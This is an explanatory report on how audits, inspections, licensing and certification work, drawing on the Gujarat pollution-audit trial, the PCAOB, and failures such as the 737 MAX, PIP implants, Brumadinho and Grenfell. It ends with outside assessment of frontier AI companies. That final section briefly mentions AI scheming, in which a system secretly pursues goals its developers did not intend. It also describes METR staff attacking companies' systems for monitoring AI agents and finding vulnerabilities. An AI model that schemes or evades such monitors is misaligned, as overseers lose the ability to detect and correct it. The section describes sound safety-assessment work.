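In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the audits were honest and whether hiring auditors differently would improve them.

Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and the board to recertify each team every two years, and a firm could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while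 taking and analyzing those samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

With the board's help, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual arrangement (240 plants) | Changed arrangement (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
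| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About $480 on average | $900, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050, depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants audited under the usual arrangement and repeated the measurements. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Honest measurements taken on different days would have differed in both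 directions, so many auditors must have been inventing numbers.

The regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit but 93 passed the audit, so at least 52 of those that passed were over the limit. Overall, 59 percent of plants were over the limit, compared with at least about 56 percent of those that passed.

Under the changed arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within its limit. Across all pollutants, these false reports fell from about 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so better auditors don't explain the change.

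About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the changed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the average effect larger. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

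The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported accurately. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was willing to punish it.

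### What the Gujarat trial leaves open

Before the trial, Gujarat already had numerical limits, a standard way to measure pollution, trained auditors and penalties for polluters. But the auditors were not independent, and there was no real check on their work. The trial changed both at once, so it can't show whether independence alone would have been enough.

The researchers bundled the changes partly because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also expected some changes to achieve little alone. Paying auditors from a central pool, for example, would not by itself stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. The accuracy bonus probably helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped in the group with the changes but not in the comparison group. This evidence depends on assumptions about how pollution was already changing.

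The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the usual system a "disingenuous" baseline, because anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than auditors whom the plants chose and paid. He added that randomly assigned audits were already common for small public works in some Indian states. His criticism is a good reason not to expect an 80 percent improvement where auditors mostly do their job. But the payment arrangement is ordinary, since the audited company hired the auditor in every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

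Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials no say in who audits each plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. According to CAG of India's *Other important issues*, the national auditor later checked 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on large plants such as power stations and refineries. Only six included an estimate of the plant's total air emissions, and five of the six calculations were wrong. The pollution board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. These plants were much larger than those in the trial, so the review does not contradict the trial's results, but it suggests that random assignment achieves little if nobody scrutinizes the reports.

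India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

The repeat checks worked because two laboratories can sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks and compare numbers. An auditor's opinion of how well a company manages its risks would be harder to check. Duflo and colleagues also note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year may suit them better. AI auditors would also need time to learn about their clients. Because only a few companies train the most capable models, even randomly assigned auditors would repeatedly get the same clients.

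### Random inspections of workplaces

California chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

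Despite its title, the study was not a full randomized trial. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industries and regions. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason.

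The same researchers later studied a true lottery, in which OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, chose workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010 from a list of those with high injury rates. The study covered 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that selection for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

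Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces and visited 24 percent of the others within three years, which makes the two groups more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection reduces serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. That estimate covers a longer period and probably corrects for the extra visits. The researchers committed in advance to the analysis that produced the 3 percent estimate, so they could not have picked it for its result. Together, the studies suggest a real but modest benefit.

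The inspections were also cheap for OSHA. Each cost the agency about $3,400 and, on the more cautious estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. This excludes what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

OSHA's inspectors are government officials with legal powers, and their visits don't produce a certificate that a customer can rely on. The studies are therefore better evidence for outside inspection backed by penalties than for voluntary certification.

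### Licensed midwives

Between 1900 and 1940, many states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used differences in when the laws began to separate their effect from national trends. Suppose that maternal deaths fell from 100 to 80 in a state with a new law, and from 100 to 87 over the same years in similar states without one. Assuming that deaths would have fallen to 87 without the law, its estimated effect is the further drop from 87 to 80, a reduction of 8 percent.

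Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 7 to 8 percent and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. The estimate could be misleading if states tended to improve their hospitals in the same years that they licensed midwives. But the laws differed in their details and some were municipal, so the estimate draws on more than a single before-and-after comparison.

They called this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health. When they published an earlier version, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, they knew of no previous statistical study linking licenses to consumers' safety, although Wyoming had been licensing engineers for more than a century.

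Kiser found a different result in births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The effect of a license depends heavily on what people could do before it existed. The early laws added a requirement for women who were already delivering babies, whereas the recent ones gave mothers more choice.

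### Engineers' pay and engineering failures

The statistical work on engineers covers pay and working hours rather than safety. Hur and colleagues scored how strict each state's licensing rules were, counting requirements such as examinations and experience, and compared the scores with these outcomes for civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012. The effects of stricter rules were small and often indistinguishable from zero.

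This is weak evidence against the suspicion that engineers use licensing to raise their pay, because the data showed which state's rules applied to each engineer but not whether that engineer had a license. Most engineers don't have one, so a large effect on the licensed minority might not show up in the average. The study also did not measure whether licensed engineers' structures fail less often.

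The effect of engineer licensing on safety is hard to measure for two reasons. Every state has licensed engineers since 1947, so there are no unlicensed states for comparison, and serious failures are rare. Suppose licensing prevents 8 percent of fatal dam failures, about the same effect as the midwife laws had on maternal deaths, and researchers compare equal groups of states with and without licensing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, they would need about 2,400 failures in the unlicensed group, which would take 2,400 years at one failure a year. Even if licensing prevented half of all failures, they would need 47 years.

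In the early twentieth century, childbirth killed thousands of American women a year, and the factories in Gujarat polluted every day, so researchers could detect changes in the deaths and the pollution. Trials and statistics of this kind can't show whether audits or licenses prevent catastrophes that happen once in a generation. A measure that reduces everyday harm may do nothing to prevent such catastrophes if they have different causes.

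### Why occupations obtained licenses

Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, asked whether states licensed occupations because customers could no longer judge specialized work or because practitioners wanted less competition. They examined what predicted licensing laws for eleven occupations in the Progressive Era, roughly the 1890s to 1920, and whether the laws kept newcomers out. For medicine, they also looked at death rates, malpractice and doctors' earnings. They concluded that customers' lack of information explained the evidence better than practitioners' desire to limit competition.

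In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues assembled a database of licensing laws for hundreds of occupations from 1870 to 2020. In an earlier draft, Carollo and colleagues found that a state was significantly more likely to license an occupation once its members had formed a state professional association.

Both findings can be true. People with specialized knowledge have more reason to form an association, and the association can then lobby for a law, much as engineers' societies did.

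### Inspecting the auditors

In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of public companies and inspect their work. Each year the board inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and look for serious deficiencies, which are cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The audited company's accounts may still have been correct. The figures below are for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) and come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and Flook's (2026) *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

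| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did worse in 2025, with rates of 34 and 33 percent. Inspectors also found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate how common bad audits are, but two decades of inspections have not eliminated them.

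It is harder to know whether inspections have made audits better. The published deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that are deficient, multiplied by the chance that inspectors detect a deficiency and keep it in the final report. Suppose a quarter of audits were deficient in 2024 and 80 percent of those deficiencies reached the report, which gives the published 20 percent. The rate would drop to 8 percent if only a tenth of audits were deficient and 80 percent of deficiencies still reached the report, or if audits were as bad as before and only 32 percent did.

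George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, suspects that oversight has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the recent trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent in 2025, and that the odds of a fall to 8 percent by luck were about 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had by then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. Kramer admits he is speculating, since the law keeps this process secret.

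Penalties became rarer at about the same time. In 2025, the board completed 28 enforcement cases over audits before its chair left in July and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

There is also evidence of real improvement. The Big Four's deficiency rate had already fallen in 2024, under the previous leadership. Inspectors were still finding deficiencies in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) credits the firms with "meaningful progress", though the center represents the audit industry. The earlier rise in the rate is just as ambiguous. According to an article reposted by CAalley, firms argued in private that inspectors had begun to count minor errors.

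In Gujarat, researchers could tell whether a plant was cleaner or its auditor more lenient because someone else measured the same chimney. The accounting board could do something similar by having a separate team reinspect a random sample of audits each year against fixed criteria. Some researchers propose a similar board for AI auditors. It would need such a check from the start because there would be no past record to compare its early deficiency rates with.

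## Accident inquiries: certified products and structures that failed

Inquiries can examine catastrophes that are too rare to study statistically. Investigators can also demand emails, test results and contracts that a certifier may never see. The four cases below concern an airliner, a breast implant, a dam and the outside wall of a block of flats.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, by amending a type certificate that dated from 1967. On October 29, 2018, one of the planes crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and killed 157. On both planes, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The false reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

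Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, made it handle badly in some conditions. The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and in maneuvers that airline pilots almost never fly, and moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found problems at lower speeds too, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

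Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the tanker version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, while the MAX version used one sensor and could act repeatedly.

The safety paperwork did not keep up with the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the expanded software. It also questioned a calculation. Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the rules allowed about one in 10 million flight hours. But the assessment also assumed a probability of only 1 in 1,000 that the plane would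 be in certain flight conditions. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was then enough to meet the target:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The review said this was not a standard approach. It seems especially hard to justify for software that relies on one sensor, because a broken sensor can report an extreme angle during an ordinary climb, as happened on both flights.

Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA under delegation knew about weaknesses in MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four delegated employees knew of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule required them to. In 2013, a delegated employee agreed to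 a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Another asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who replied said they felt undue pressure.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept the right to approve the safety assessment for the stabilizer, but handed that over too in December.

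Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS had changed, and that FAA staff observed the new version in flight tests. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff did know, but that its certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. Access to information was therefore only part of the problem, because what the FAA knew did not reach the people who needed it.

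The House report is the work of one party's staff, but the other reviews support its main findings about oversight. They also suggest that the certification process was weak. The Department of Transportation's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Yet the inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The Max went through that process with a fatal flaw that some Boeing employees had noticed.

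### Delegation to Boeing since the crashes

The 2020 law that gave the FAA more control over delegated staff also requires manufacturers to tell the agency about any system, such as MCAS, that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The law has not ended the pressure on delegated staff. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites continued reports of such pressure from the inspector general, whistleblowers and an expert panel that the law created. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to existing models.

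The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAXs in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production faults. In May 2025, it renewed its broader delegation of authority to Boeing for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some planes in alternating weeks. Inspectors found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, according to the FAA (2026). On July 20, 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAXs and 787s.

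Alternating weeks are a sensible test because they show whether results differ when the company's own staff make the decision. But everyone knew whose week it was, and the comparison covered only whether finished planes matched the approved design, so it would not detect a flaw in the design itself, like the one in MCAS. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments for the MAX-7, a smaller model approved in August 2026 after almost a decade of review.

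### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a company that makes high-risk medical devices must get approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a government has designated. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). The approval covered implants filled with medical silicone, but for years PIP sold implants that contained industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Many later had surgery to remove them. A French court sent PIP's founder and several managers to prison for fraud, as the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports.

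TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's procedures and records on pre-announced visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from a clinic might have exposed the fraud. UL's inspectors were already buying labeled wire from shops in the early 1920s to catch problems that factory visits could miss.

PIP had become insolvent, so some patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, lost in 2013 and again on appeal, according to CMS's *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities under MDD 93/42*. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body owes to patients. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court considered the purpose of the certifier's role to be protecting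 patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the certifier. The court also held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem.

A French appeals court sided with the certifier TÜV Rheinland in July 2015 against six distributors and 1,700 women, but an appeals court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

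Liability affects certifiers' incentives as well as compensation. A certifier that patients can sue could lose far more than the future fees at stake in Strausz's model. EU rules adopted in 2017 took a more direct approach by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices.

### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back wet mining waste collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, had given Vale a signed declaration that the dam was stable.

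TÜV SÜD's engineers, unlike PIP's auditors, had found that what they were assessing did not meet the standard. Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing, so engineers set a higher minimum. Suppose the minimum is 1.3 and a dam's factor is 1.1. The assessor should refuse to declare the dam stable, but could lower the minimum to 1.05 and pass it.

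TÜV SÜD similarly lowered the required safety factor below the one it had measured, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*. It cited a scientific article to justify this, but a committee appointed by Vale's board later found that the article was not meant to set minimum factors. The committee also identified a conflict of interest, because TÜV SÜD had accepted a much larger consulting contract from Vale around the time of the audit. After Enron, American law limited how accounting firms could combine auditing and consulting in this way.

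There were other warnings. The World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes an audit that found faults which earlier audits had reported and nobody had corrected. Many records from the dam's water-pressure gauges were missing, and some of the others gave a water level above the ground surface. In September 2018, Vale hired another firm, Tractebel, to certify the dam, but Tractebel's inspectors refused, according to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*. The refusal had little effect because Vale could still use a declaration from TÜV SÜD.

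TÜV SÜD says that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time, and that it warned against drilling, heavy machinery and explosions in the accompanying report. Brazilian government labor inspectors later examined drilling as one possible trigger of the collapse. But a dam that might collapse from drilling has very little safety margin, and people who relied on the declaration would not have learned this from the word "stable".

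Brazilian prosecutors have charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation in late 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in a 24-story block of flats in London spread to the outside wall and up the building, killing 72 people. The wall's cladding panels, Reynobond 55 PE, had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

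The manufacturer, Arconic, had a 2008 certificate for the panels from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a leading private certifier of building products. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), Arconic gave the certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support their use on the tower. The contractor passed it on to the main builder and the architect.

Builders can rivet Arconic's cladding panels flat to a wall or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. Riveted panels had earned a fairly good European fire rating, while cassettes had failed badly. Arconic gave the BBA only the riveted result, although its contract required it to hand over all its test data, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. The BBA's certificate stated that the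 panels "may be regarded" as meeting a British fire grade, based partly on the riveted panels' rating and partly on a test of a different, more fire-retardant product. The BBA never saw the cassette result, but it could have noticed that it had not received one.

The inquiry found similar problems with insulation. In 2014, Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, passed a large fire test by putting fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall. The test report did not mention the boards, so anyone repeating the test from the published description would have built a different wall. According to Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*, the inquiry concluded that Celotex acted "with the complicity of" the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran the test.

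A rival, Kingspan, passed a test in 2005 on one complete wall system containing its insulation. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that the company then marketed the insulation for high-rise buildings in general, with supporting certificates from the BBA and another body. This is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

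### Britain's slow move toward licensing

The inquiry called for the main contractors on high-risk buildings to be licensed and for the government to regulate fire engineers, who design how a building will resist fire and let people escape. Anyone in Britain could call themselves a fire engineer. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Building Regulations* quotes two further recommendations, for more places on master's courses and for an "authoritative statement" of what a competent fire engineer should know. The ACM had opposed licensing software engineers because their field had no such agreed statement.

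An expert panel produced the statement in December 2025. The UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) sets out how ministers plan to build the profession, but legal control of the title and the work is still to come. According to the Institution of Fire Engineers' *A single construction regulator*, a transitional board is drafting proposals, and a strategy for all building occupations is due in spring 2027. Fire Safety Matters' *Single Construction Regulator and Fire Engineering* adds that a working group is considering which building work to reserve for qualified people. From March to June 2026, the government consulted on mandatory certification for people who assess fire risks in buildings (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

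The strategy will arrive almost ten years after the fire. Texas created its engineering board within months of the New London school explosion, without first establishing what a competent engineer needed to know. Britain's slower approach may produce a more meaningful license, but the public must do without one until then.

### Which conditions failed

| Case | What the assessor approved | Who paid the assessor | Conditions that failed |
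|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | An aircraft design | Taxpayers paid the FAA; Boeing paid its delegated staff | Stable object, competent assessors, independence with access |
| PIP | A manufacturer's quality system | PIP | Stable object, access |
| Brumadinho | The stability of a dam | Vale | Written standard, independence, consequences |
| Grenfell Tower | Cladding panels | Arconic | Repeatable test (for the insulation), stable object, access |

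The 737 MAX entry on competence is based on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that some FAA engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience with key technical aspects of the plane.

In all four cases, insiders (Boeing's test pilot, PIP's staff, TÜV SÜD's engineers and Arconic's managers) knew about the danger or the deception before the public did, so better science would not have helped much. They all worked for the company seeking approval or for a firm it was paying, and none of them got the product or structure taken out of use.

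To detect the silicone that PIP had hidden, TÜV Rheinland needed the power to arrive unannounced and take samples. Without that power, even an independent and entirely honest assessor could have missed it.

### Safe flights and famous failures

Inquiries examine accidents, so they don't show how rarely certified planes crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and counted one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is about 39 times lower, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

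The review, whose members came mostly from agencies that certify aircraft, credits certification with a major role in this record. That is plausible, since regulators require fatigue tests and backup systems that clearly prevent accidents. But over the same decades, engines became more reliable, pilots began training in realistic simulators, and new instruments warned them when they were about to hit the ground. Accident investigators also traced failures that regulators and airlines then corrected. The same certified models crash more often in some countries than in others, so safety must also depend heavily on maintenance, crews and air traffic control, which a type certificate doesn't cover. There is also no fleet of uncertified airliners to compare with the certified ones.

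Case studies of famous failures cannot show whether certification makes failures less likely. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 certified dams fail, compared with 100 of 10,000 otherwise identical dams without certificates. Certification has prevented 90 percent of failures, but someone who studied only the 10 certified dams that failed would find a flawed approval in every case. Ten case studies would look just as bad if 200 certified dams had failed and certification had doubled the failure rate. Where the law requires a certificate, as it does for airliners, almost every product that fails will have one.

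Famous cases are also more likely to involve scandal than honest ignorance. Concealment would look less universal if the cases included the Comet airliners, whose engineers knew too little about metal fatigue. Hindsight is another source of bias, because the House investigators, who had about 600,000 pages of records, already knew which piece of software had failed. Boeing's engineers presumably raised questions about many other systems that turned out to be harmless.

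One well-documented case disproves the claim that a valid certificate guarantees safety, and several can show how certificates go wrong. Such cases show much less about how often certifiers succeed. Tractebel's refusal, for example, became widely known only because the dam collapsed. If Vale had acted on it and made the dam safe, few people outside the company would have heard of it.

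## Observation: how outside assessors examine AI companies

PIP's staff could hide industrial silicone because the auditors announced their visits and took no samples. An AI company could hide far more, because its newest models, training records and internal test results are on its own computers, and outsiders usually see them only with its permission. Most assessors have therefore worked by invitation, on terms they negotiate with each company.

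The best-known assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists several others. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Irregular specializes in cybersecurity. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

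### The steps of an assessment

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research. The assessment went roughly as follows, with some differences in METR's June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

1. Contract. The two sides agree on the scope, confidentiality and who controls publication. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that covered only AI research and development. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a standard nondisclosure agreement.
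2. Access. Anthropic let METR send requests to the model for 10 business days and read its step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.
3. Documents and interviews. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview.
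4. Tests. METR ran a few of its own. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.
5. Draft. METR wrote a summary of its findings.
6. Company review. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text before publication.
7. Redaction. A company may remove confidential details, either during its review or under a separate right in the contract.
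8. Publication. METR approved the final wording, which appeared in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic's own report on the model's abilities and risks.

METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. If Anthropic had left out a worrying benchmark result, METR might not have noticed, just as the British Board of Agrément never saw Arconic's failed cassette test.

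Some assessments examine a company's arguments instead of a model. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough, and METR reviews the reasoning. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and arranged interviews with key employees.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new releases, which makes sense because a model that a company uses internally can do harm before any customer sees it.

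METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. These exercises come closest to what UL's engineers did when they tied down the foot switch of a hand dryer. They find specific faults that the company can fix, though a short search can't show how many remain.

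### What companies say assessments are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published guidance on third-party assessments in August 2025. As Hurel and colleagues summarize it, outside assessors can confirm that a developer's own tests are sound, check its claims with independent methods, or add skills and staff that it lacks. In each role, they complement the developer's internal work rather than replace it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence about them.

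None of these roles includes the power to refuse approval. UL could withhold its label and the FAA could withhold a type certificate, but an AI assessor who finds a serious problem can only report it and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Assessments vary so much in depth that readers learn little from the phrase "independently assessed" alone. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, based on how much an auditor can see and how much they must take on trust.

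Suppose a company claims that its AI system refuses to help users design biological weapons.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit, mainly of particular systems. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could test the system's refusals but might have to accept the company's word that customers get the same version.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and looks at risks across the company. They could compare the tested version with deployment records and ask employees whether any customers have an exemption.
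- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions unchecked and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Auditors would need ways to confirm that the deployment records themselves were complete.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification and is strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company. The auditors' conclusion would have to hold even if managers had falsified the records and told employees to lie.

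Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of practice at the time and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible and called for research and pilot projects to develop them.

Employees of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions helped write the proposal, and all three organizations could gain work if auditing expands. But the proposal places the best existing practice, including some of their own, on its lowest level, which makes its assessment more credible.

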